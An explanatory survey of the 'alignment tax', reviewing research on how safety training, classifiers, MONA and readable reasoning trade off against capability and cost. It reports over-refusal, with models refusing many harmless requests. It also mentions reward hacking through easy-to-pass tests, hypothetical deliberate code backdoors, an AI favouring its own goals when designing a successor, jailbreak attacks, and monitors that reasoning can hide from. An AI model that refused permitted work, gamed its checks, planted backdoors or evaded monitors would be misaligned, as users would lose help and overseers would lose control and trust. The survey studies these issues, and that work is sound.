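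### The same method can become more expensive

A rival's breakthrough doesn't make an existing aligned system any less aligned. But it can greatly increase the alignment tax of the method that produced the system, because the tax is measured against an unaligned baseline, which the breakthrough improves.

Suppose a method works only on models that do their reasoning in text people can read. The aligned model needs 105 units of computing for a job, and the unaligned baseline needs 100, so the tax is 5%. Then someone discovers that models can do the same job with 50 units if they reason in a form nobody can read. The aligned model still needs 105, and the tax is now

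$$100\% \times \left(\frac{105}{50} - 1\right) = 110\%$$

The aligned model has not changed. If the discovery had worked equally well for models with readable reasoning, the aligned model would need 52.5 units and the tax would still be 5%. So an improvement in the baseline raises the tax when the alignment method prevents developers from using it. This helps explain why Christiano distrusted methods that rule out a particular technique, since their tax depends on how useful that technique turns out to be.

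Human oversight can add to the alignment tax in a similar way. If an AI takes ten hours to finish a design and an engineer takes one hour to check it, checking adds 10% to the time. If a better AI finishes the design in one hour, the same check adds 100%. In his interview, Christiano described a harder case, in which an AI recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with an argument that no physicist can follow. People can approve the design without understanding it, or reject it and lose whatever it would have achieved. Requiring people to understand every design sacrifices little while AIs propose things that human engineers might have thought of, but it excludes all of the best designs once those are beyond human understanding.

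## Why should making an AI safe cost anything?

A safety requirement rules out some of the systems that a developer could otherwise build. If $U(x)$ is how useful a system $x$ is to the developer, then

$$\max_{x \in \text{safe}} U(x) \le \max_{x \in \text{all}} U(x)$$

because the best safe system is also one of the systems on the right-hand side. The same reasoning applies to the plans of a finished system. An AI negotiator that never lies has to pass up any deal it could have won only by lying, though it may win other deals if people come to trust it.

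A developer who could always find the best system would therefore never gain from a safety requirement. Real developers can't do that, and how much they lose or gain depends on how they make the system safe.

### Safety training can disturb other skills

A language model stores all its skills in the same parameters, so a change that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests can also affect how it does algebra. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

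Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the developer's software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to improve at the task. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work out what one safety step costs a model that reasons at length before answering. If $g_s$ is the gradient for safety, $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning and $\eta$ the size of the step, the loss in reasoning performance is approximately

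$$-\eta \langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is negative when the gradients conflict, and the step worsens reasoning only in that case. When they agree, reasoning improves and the tax is negative.

A model with just two parameters might have a safety gradient of $(3, -1)$ and a reasoning gradient of $(0, 1)$. The dot product of the two is $-1$, so a step of 0.01 times the safety gradient lowers reasoning performance by about 0.01. Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient, which leaves $(3, 0)$. This keeps 95% of the gradient's length and, to a first approximation, leaves reasoning performance unchanged. But if the safety gradient were $(1, -3)$, the same correction would keep only 32% of its length, so protecting reasoning would mean giving up most of the safety training.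 The correction also protects only the skills that the developer includes in the calculation.

Developers have other remedies, such as mixing general training data into the safety training, which takes more computing, or penalising large changes to the model, which also holds back the changes that make it safer. Interference is only part of the explanation. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* also mentions poorly chosen data, badly specified goals and badly calibrated refusals.

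Interference would be easy to avoid if safety depended on a part of the model that did little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five open models. They identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the parameters most. Then they trained the models further, on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the change that lay along those directions. This improved the models' maths in the first case and made them more harmful in the second, and both effects were larger than those of equally large changes in random directions. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part of the change along those directions, harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in maths. These directions seem to matter for learning of every kind, so a developer probably can't confine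 safety training to a separate part of the model. The experiments don't rule out a more complicated, nonlinear separation.

### Caution can block useful work

Much safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. The model may then associate refusal with the wrong part of the request. If many harmful examples began "write a step-by-step guide to", the model might start refusing to write harmless guides. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls the harmless wording that remains when the explicitly harmful words are removed a "refusal trigger". Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal representations than harmless requests they accepted.

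Safety training can make a model refuse ordinary requests from an early stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that its probability of refusing such requests reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), one kind of refusal training nearly eliminated unsafe answers from Qwen3-8B but raised its refusals of harmless test prompts from 2% to 74%.

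Comparisons across models give mixed evidence on this trade-off. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal in 32 leading models. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation between unsafe behaviour and over-refusal in 72 models, although within some model families the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions. Lowering a medical test's threshold for a positive result catches more disease but produces more false alarms, while a better test can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Developers may likewise be able to avoid much of this tax by teaching models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

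Some refusals make a model less useful even though the request is not harmless in the usual sense. *Blind Refusal* studies requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. These requests do involve breaking a rule, so tests that use only innocent prompts miss this loss of usefulness.

### Byrnes's dials

Even with flawless training, developers would have to decide how much to check and restrict a system. In October 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that any plan for building AGI will contain what he called safety-capabilities tradeoff dials, settings that developers can turn to make a system safer but less capable, or the reverse.

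Testing before release is one example. Some testing makes a system more capable, because the team learns how it works, but beyond a certain point more testing adds no capability and takes staff and computing away from the next model. Requiring human approval, as in Christiano's accelerator example, is another. Giving an AI money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access lets it do more, but makes a failure harder to contain. An AI that interprets laws and customs very conservatively will avoid some bad actions, but it will also pass up some very good ones.

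A list of examples can't prove that dials are inevitable. But the testing dial would disappear only if further testing were pointless, either because everyone was already certain the system was safe or because the system could fool any test. The first is very unlikely with a new kind of AI. In the second case, the developer still has to choose between releasing the system and giving up its benefits, which is also a dial. So Byrnes is probably right that some tax will always exist, but it could be tiny.

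Byrnes concluded that researchers shouldn't reject a proposal just because it has a dial. He would reject one if the safe AI couldn't come up with some of an unsafe AI's plans, even with extra time and computing, and was also too weak to help with advanced safety research. For any other proposal, he would ask how high the tax is. A commenter replied that it matters more whether outsiders can check the dial's setting. Byrnes agreed that this would help, but pointed out that people comply more readily with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one.

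### Young's geometry of the trade-off

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the size of the trade-off from a model's internal workings. A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction, $v$, makes the model safer, and that moving it in another direction, $c$, makes it more capable at some task. Safety training can move the point by a distance of at most $B$, because developers penalise large changes to the model. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given change in capability $\Delta_C$ is

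$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

At 120°, safety and capability partly conflict. A developer who maximizes safety gains $B$ of safety and loses $0.5B$ of capability. One who keeps capability unchanged still gains $B \sin 120°$, or about $0.87B$, of safety, so the first developer loses all that capability for only the last $0.13B$. The closer the angle gets to 180°, the less safety a developer can gain without losing capability.

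Young summarises the trade-off as a tax rate $\tau$, the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto the capability directions. With one capability, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$.

| Angle | Capability change when safety is pushed to the limit | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Tax rate $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | $+B$ | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | $+0.5B$ | $0.87B$ | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | $B$ | 0 |
| 120° | $-0.5B$ | $0.87B$ | 0.25 |
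| 180° | $-B$ | 0 | 1 |

In Young's equation, making a system safer reduces capability only at angles above 90°. At 0° the equation becomes $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together, and the one-for-one loss happens at 180°. Young is therefore wrong to describe angles near 0°, the "entangled regime", as the hard case where every gain in safety sacrifices nearly as much capability. Squaring removes the sign, so $\tau$ is 0.25 both at 60°, where maximum safety adds capability, and at 120°, where it reduces capability.

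Young's description would make sense if $v$ pointed towards danger, as when a dangerous skill and a useful one share a direction. But then the direction of safety would be the opposite of $v$, at 180° to the useful skill. $\tau$ correctly measures how much safety a developer can gain without changing capability at all, which is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. But developers have no reason to stop capability from rising, so a measure of the alignment tax needs the sign, which the formula of Sun and colleagues keeps. Young also keeps it in a separate result, which shows that capability improvements can add to safety when the two directions agree.

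A similar problem affects Young's claim that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety goals. The restriction only removes options, so it can't increase what the developer can achieve in total. Suppose the two goals are at right angles, and the capability lies at 60° to one and 120° to the other. By Young's measure, holding the capability fixed raises the equal gain available on both goals from 71% to 82%. But the 82% is a percentage of what remains attainable on each goal after the restriction, which is 87% of what was attainable before. As a percentage of the original amount, the gain is still 71% (82% of 87%).

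### Would a larger model pay less?

Young also predicts how $\tau$ changes with a model's width $d$, the number of values in its internal representation. Models have to represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. A wider model has more room to keep them apart. If the unrelated features point in random directions, then roughly

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

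where $m'$ is the number of capabilities that have no real connection to safety. With 100 of them, the second term is 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000. If the wider model also has ten times as many such capabilities, the term stays at 0.1.

The first term, $\tau_0$, doesn't shrink, because it comes from capabilities that are inherently connected to safety. Young's example is persuasion. Understanding what a reader believes and anticipating objections help with both honest argument and manipulation. Young suggests measuring $\tau$ for each task in models of different widths. If $\tau$ falls as width increases, the tax is an engineering problem that larger models will solve. If it levels off, the trade-off is fundamental.

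The missing sign undermines this test too, because a capability that always makes models safer would also have a $\tau$ that levels off. Random overlaps are as likely to help as to hurt, so the shrinking term measures how much safety training changes other skills, not how much it harms them.

The prediction also depends on strong assumptions. Young acknowledges that real models don't arrange features at random, that safety may not correspond to a straight line, and that the equations hold only for small changes. The equations describe average behaviour, so they don't cover attackers who search for the worst case. The equations also assume that $v$ is the right definition of safety. The paper includes no new experiments. Earlier results fit the theory, but Young notes that they would fit any theory with an adjustable trade-off.

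### The case for a negative tax

The angles below 90° correspond to a view that some researchers held before Young's paper. According to *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), constraints often make an AI system valuable. Post-training narrows the range of text a model produces, but more of that text is useful, and customers prefer reliability to the lost variety. This doesn't contradict the inequality above, because a constraint can lead developers to a better system than they would have found without it.

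The same post argues that nobody wants to buy some of the most dangerous capabilities. An AI that can plan billions of years ahead is worth no more to a customer today than one that plans much less far ahead, so removing that ability costs almost nothing. The argument is weaker for more ordinary capabilities, since a company might pay a lot for an AI that plans ten years ahead.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, imagines a technique that eliminates extinction risk and improves AI so much that every competitor has to adopt it. Its main existing example is training on human feedback, which all the leading companies use, largely because it makes better products. The post quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that such training made its large models more capable. It credits the success of OpenAI's o1 to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but a commenter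 points out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied training o1 that way.

Some people in the AI industry call an investment an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to help align very powerful future AI and to improve the company's finances within 3 to 12 months. One proposed example is Elicit, an AI research assistant that divides research tasks into small steps that people can supervise. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so making the product more transparent also makes it more valuable. Startups may overlook other windfalls because they plan only a few months ahead, and those that find one have a reason to keep it secret.

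Whether the tax is ever negative depends on the baseline. Most of these examples use the pretrained model. A fairer choice is a model trained on human feedback that rewards helpful answers and ignores harm. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that an aligned model probably still has a small tax compared with that baseline, if only because it refuses some requests. The tax can't be negative if the baseline is the best possible unaligned model. An alignment technique that also makes a model more useful is still very good news, because companies will adopt it without persuasion.

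### Is a more useful model a better aligned one?

Another commenter on the post argues that human feedback makes the alignment problem worse. It teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which may hide the remaining failures, and it makes AI more profitable, so companies build more of it. The post's response is that without such training, today's models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. It also warns against "safetywashing", where developers present gains in capability as progress on safety.

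Both sides could be right, since feedback may reduce misuse now but make later failures harder to notice. In the formal model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), training can improve an AI's average behaviour while making its remaining failures harder to predict. A low tax could also mean that training didn't change much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence from selected models that some post-training changes refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge and reasoning. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

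A third commenter gives a hypothetical example of a genuine tax, in which a pretrained model sometimes writes professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the aligned version reliably writes novice code without one. A customer who can't detect the backdoor will prefer the first model. Companies have much less commercial reason to fix failures that customers can't see than failures they notice.

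## How much capability does safety training cost?

In experiments since 2022, the performance tax of safety training has ranged from nothing to about half of a model's accuracy. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and tests, but a lot comes from differences in the training method.

### Forgetting under human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that training on human feedback made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, at choosing the sensible continuation of a passage and at translating French into English. They tested three sizes of model, all with GPT-3's architecture. They judged alignment mainly by how much the 40 contractors who rated the answers liked them, but also tested for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. When asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced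 about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of bias.

The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing two kinds of training updates. Some raised the score that predicted the contractors' preferences, and others raised the probability the model gave to text from its original pretraining data. The contractors liked the answers just as much.

The remaining losses probably mattered little to customers. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests people sent to OpenAI's models, 45.6% asked for new text. Only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text, which is roughly what the reading tests measure. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The 71% figure is the fairer comparison, because a developer who ignored alignment would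 still write a good prompt.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked forgetting during the training of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which gave them a baseline. Then they generated several answers to each prompt with the model and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too, so the size of the tax depended partly on when training stopped.

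They tried stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. These methods reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward. The best compromise was usually to average each parameter's values before and after the feedback training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the baseline model and $\theta$ is the model after feedback training. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which by this formula keeps a fifth of the change. They also tried mixing in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues had done. Even with four times as much pretraining text as feedback data, this did worse than averaging on two of three tests, probably because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

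Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the other skills, so the original training had destroyed some capability without gaining any alignment in return. But averaging didn't remove the whole tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that a slight loss remains after this method and a later one.

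### Larger losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses. They trained each of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all descended from the same Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, every response is the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,000 new harmful requests and had an automated judge count the harmful answers.

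Before safety training, the model s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the requests. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the Qwen model had scored before reasoning training. SafeChain cut harmful answers to 30.8%, and accuracy fell to 56.3%. For each percentage point of harmful answers removed, the model lost about half a point of accuracy with DirectRefusal and a quarter of a point with SafeChain.

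Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but in one of their own results, a model lost capability without becoming safer. After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on a science test, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point on the same test, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The responses in SafeChain came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself.

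The length of the reasoning in the safety data may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and skill. Yet DirectRefusal, which had the shortest reasoning, did the most damage to skill, perhaps because repeating a six-word thought 1,000 times teaches a model to stop reasoning.

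The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors, so its development tax was close to zero. But the method is crude, and a company selling a product would be unlikely to rely on it alone. Huang and colleagues also warn that they only trained models to imitate example answers. Their result may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

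Sun and colleagues applied two standard reinforcement learning methods, with a single reward for safe responses, to smaller reasoning models. Average scores across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to about 62% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 73.4% to about 72% for one with 14 billion. These losses of 1 to 4 points are far smaller than the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost after training on DirectRefusal, although the models and tests differ.

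### Protecting skills with gradient projection

Sun and colleagues' own method removes the part of each safety step that would worsen reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a stricter version. At intervals during training, the software calculates gradients on small samples of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then removes everything in the safety gradient $g_s$ that lies along those directions:

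$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - U U^\top g_s$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the two general gradients. Unlike Sun and colleagues' correction, removing these directions from a safety step also discards any part that would have improved helpfulness or truthfulness.

The experiments start from two small models already trained to follow instructions, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary two-stage safety training on 10,000 examples lowered Qwen's score on a test of following precise instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%. With projection, Qwen scored 64.0%. Llama's score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% without projection and to 57.7% with it, still a loss of nearly 10 points.

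Projection still did not protect skills outside the samples. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 72.1% with ordinary safety training and to 70.6% with projection. Projection also improved Llama's safety somewhat less than ordinary training did. On StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, Llama's score rose from 56.6% to 94.5% with projection and to 99.9% with ordinary training.

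*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports an average gain across ten tests, which projection raises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. The published figures match a plain average of the percentage change on each test, so a test with a starting score near zero can dominate the result. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama answered 1.90% correctly at first, 0.28% after ordinary safety training and 3.28% with projection. The 3-point difference between the two methods adds about 16 points to the average gain, more than the entire 13.3-point improvement. The paper itself advises relying on the results for individual tests, which are much better evidence.

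Projection also lengthens training. One stage of safety training on Qwen took 1 hour 49 minutes without it, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in instead. Both remedies therefore lower the performance tax but raise the development tax.

Sun and colleagues combine projection with rewards for safe reasoning, useful refusals and correct answers in mathematics and coding. They say this effectively eliminates the safety tax. Results for their 14-billion-parameter model support the claim, since its average score rose from 65.8% to 94.3% on the safety tests and from 73.4% to 73.8% on the capability tests. But the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test, even though its average capability score barely changed.

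Sun and colleagues also use a generous baseline. In their theory, they compare a safety step with a step of reasoning training alone, but in their results they compare the finished model with the original, which never had the extra training in mathematics and coding. A developer who ignored safety could have given the model that training too, and might have got a higher score.

Safety training also increased over-refusal. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless test prompts, and the safety-trained version refused 47.7%. The rate was 22.3% when Sun and colleagues also trained the model on harmless requests that look dangerous.

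Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 processors. Its MMLU score fell only from 86.6% to 85.3%. The model is much closer in scale to commercial systems than those in the other experiments, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge and barely measures long reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it was also nearly two years old when these results appeared in November 2026.

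### Adding examples of good behaviour to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence a model before post-training begins. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the training text about AI. For one version, about 1% of the text was artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. All versions then received the same post-training. The comparison model is a good baseline because it lacked only the added documents.

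Tice and colleagues measured alignment with scenarios that offer two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap was nearly as large on a separate set of questions for which they had written no documents (40% against 6%). After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

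The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average fell only to 47%, and most of the improvement in alignment remained. They call this a minimal safety tax, but some individual scores fell much further. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the score fell from 66% to 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Adding the documents at the very end of pretraining limited that loss to 3 points but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. Chance may explain some of these differences, since each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, too many for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs.

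### The results together

| Experiment | Model | What counted as safe | Change in safety | Capability before and after | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, up to 175B | Answers that contractors prefer | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time | Worse at reading and translation | Small losses remain |
| Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B | High reward for helpful, harmless answers | Reward rose | Worse at reading and translation | Some loss remains |
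| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | No harmful answers | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4% → 32.5% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | s1.1-32B | No harmful answers | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4% → 56.3% | Not tested |
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Llama3.1-8B | Mostly refusing harmful requests | StrongReject 56.6% → 99.9% (94.5% with projection) | Instruction following 67.3% → 43.3% | 57.7% |
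| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model, 7B | Safe answers and safe reasoning | Safety average 44.0% → 92.8% with their method | 65.5% → about 62% with standard methods | 64.8%, but more over-refusal |
| Tice and colleagues | New model, 6.9B | Choosing the aligned action | Misaligned choices 45% → 9% before post-training | 49% → 45% | 47% with late addition |

The rows can't be meaningfully averaged because each uses a different definition of "safe". For refusing harmful requests, the training method clearly makes a large difference. s1.1-32B lost either 7 or 31 points depending on which 1,000 examples were used to train it, and more careful methods reduced the average loss on other models to about one point. Much of the tax in the early experiments therefore looks avoidable, except for over-refusal, which Sun and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate.

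### What refusal tests leave out

A model that refuses to help a criminal could still deceive its developers. Refusal tests mainly measure protection against misuse by people, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky were worried about capable systems that pursue their own goals. Tice and colleagues found some evidence that training against misuse does not protect against misalignment. They took a model trained on text about well-behaved AIs and post-trained it on standard safety examples, mostly about misuse. The model then chose misaligned actions slightly more often than before. They attribute the increase to a mismatch between the two kinds of safety data.

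Their own test addresses the wider worry more directly, but it records only which of two described actions a model picks. Models this small cannot carry out a long deception, so the test can't show how they would behave if they could. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

Refusal tests can be shallow even as measures of misuse. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word, where the judge marked the correct answer as harmful. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but didn't find the word, perhaps because its reasoning had deteriorated. A model could therefore seem safer only because it had become worse at answering questions.

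A model's final answers can also be safer than its reasoning, so grading only the answers can overstate its safety. On a benchmark that grades both, DeepSeek-R1's answers were safe 94.6% of the time before Sun and colleagues trained it, but its reasoning met the benchmark's standard only 38.0% of the time. Their training raised the reasoning figure to 73.0%.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports a harder test, an automated attack that searches for wording to get past a model's refusals. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original Qwen model and 26% of the time after one stage of safety training with projection. So although the capability losses in that experiment were small, a persistent attacker could still often defeat the resulting model.

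These figures are not enough to calculate the tax on robust alignment. Applying the same methods more heavily, until every attack failed, would probably reduce capability further and cause more over-refusal. A different method might avoid these effects, as gradient projection avoided most of Qwen's loss in following instructions. Or it might preserve the model's skills but make it more expensive to run.

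## What would particular safe designs cost?

A developer can add safety without changing a model's skills by running a second system that monitors the model, though this takes extra computing. Anthropic has built such a system for its Claude models and measured its cost on customers' requests. Most other safe designs have not been measured this way. OpenAI researchers have estimated the cost of one radical design from small experimental models, and there are only guesses for several designs that exist mainly on paper.

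### Classifiers that watch the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate language models that judge whether text is harmful. One reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. To train them, Anthropic listed permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as the purification of restricted chemicals, and had a language model generate examples of each.

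The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of a test set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), compared with 14% without them. In a competitive market, the extra compute was a large expense for a filter that covered only chemical weapons.

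A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the computing cost down by a factor of almost 30. They began by making the filter more expensive. A single classifier that reads each answer together with the request was harder to fool, but it needed 50% more computing than the older pair. They then put a classifier about a third as large in front of it. The small classifier reads everything and passes on only the most suspicious tenth or so. If $c_1$ is the cost of running the first check on all traffic, $c_2$ the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic and $p$ the share passed on, the total is

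$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

If the older system's cost is set at 100, the published figures imply that $c_1$ is about 21, $c_2$ is about 64, and the total is about 28. Newer models and more efficient software explain much of this saving. The small classifier accounts for about three quarters of the new total because it reads everything.

So Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to $0.055 \times 64 \approx 3.5$, which matches the figure they report.

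If the older system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8%. The fall from 100 to 3.5 was measured, but the 0.8% is an estimate because it combines figures from two papers whose systems protected different models, and the same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

The new system flagged 0.05% of requests during a month-long trial on real traffic. That is about a third less than the 0.073% the older design refused in Cunningham and colleagues' own test. They compare the new rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper instead, which makes the improvement look larger. The version with two classifiers and no probe refused even fewer requests, at 0.036%.

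An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If chemists and biologists sent 1% of requests and received all the refusals, the system would block one in 20 of their requests.

The development tax included an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break the final system, roughly one person's working year, plus thousands of hours on earlier versions. This is small for a company of Anthropic's size. These are the best cost figures available for any safety design, although Anthropic was measuring its own product. They apply to protection against misuse in a few dangerous fields. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt the method to misaligned behaviour, but did not measure what that would cost.

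### Limiting how far ahead a model plans

Classifiers look for harmful text, so they help little when a model pursues a plan whose steps all look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind for that problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action at step $t$ that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

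$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T$$

This encourages the model to prepare the ground now for a reward much later, even if nobody understands what it is doing. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes all the later rewards and adds an approval score $a_t$:

$$r_t + a_t$$

An overseer gives each action an approval score based on how useful they expect it to be, without seeing how it turns out. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

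MONA's drawback is that the model won't learn brilliant plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They write that a model trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained normally.

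The MONA paper gives no overall percentage for this performance tax, and its experiments show why one would be hard to interpret. In one test, a model wrote checks for a small program and then wrote the program, and its score depended on whether the program passed those checks. Ordinary training produced higher scores because the model learned to write checks that were easy to pass. MONA produced lower scores but better programs, according to a separate set of thorough checks. The tax was therefore positive when measured by the score but negative when measured by how well the programs worked.

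Another test asked a model to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. In the data, an applicant's cash flow gave the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. Ordinary training produced a model that used nationality anyway. The MONA model did about as well as it could without that information. MONA would look worse in a simple comparison of accuracy, but a lender who wanted nationality ignored would have lost nothing by choosing it.

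The researchers designed these tasks so that ordinary training would go wrong. MONA probably loses the most performance in the opposite case, where the reward is accurate and long plans matter, as in Go or in programming with thorough tests. Developers could generally reduce this loss by letting the model optimise over a few steps instead of one, but that would give it more room for plans the overseer doesn't understand.

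The quality of the overseer matters too. In a toy world where a program pushes blocks into a hole, less accurate approval meant the program had to plan further ahead to do well. Good approval might require expert panels, prediction markets or whole research projects. That would be a development tax, since developers need the approval only during training. The experiments used the same feedback for both methods, so they don't measure this expense.

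Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers to catch and correct those systems' failures by cheaper means. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so the cost of MONA in a long programming or research task is still uncertain.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

To look for signs of cheating or deception, a developer can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers, or have another model read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to make this monitoring easier.

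OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and a monitor could learn more from the small model's reasoning. One likely explanation is that a large model can do more of its thinking internally between words.

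The small model costs less per token but writes many more of them. If $k$ is its cost per token relative to the large model and $m$ is how many times more tokens it writes, the tax is

$$T = 100\% \times (km - 1)$$

As a hypothetical example, a model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes 15 times as many tokens would have a tax of 50%. OpenAI reports that the swap needs more inference compute, but its summary of the results doesn't give a general percentage for the increase.

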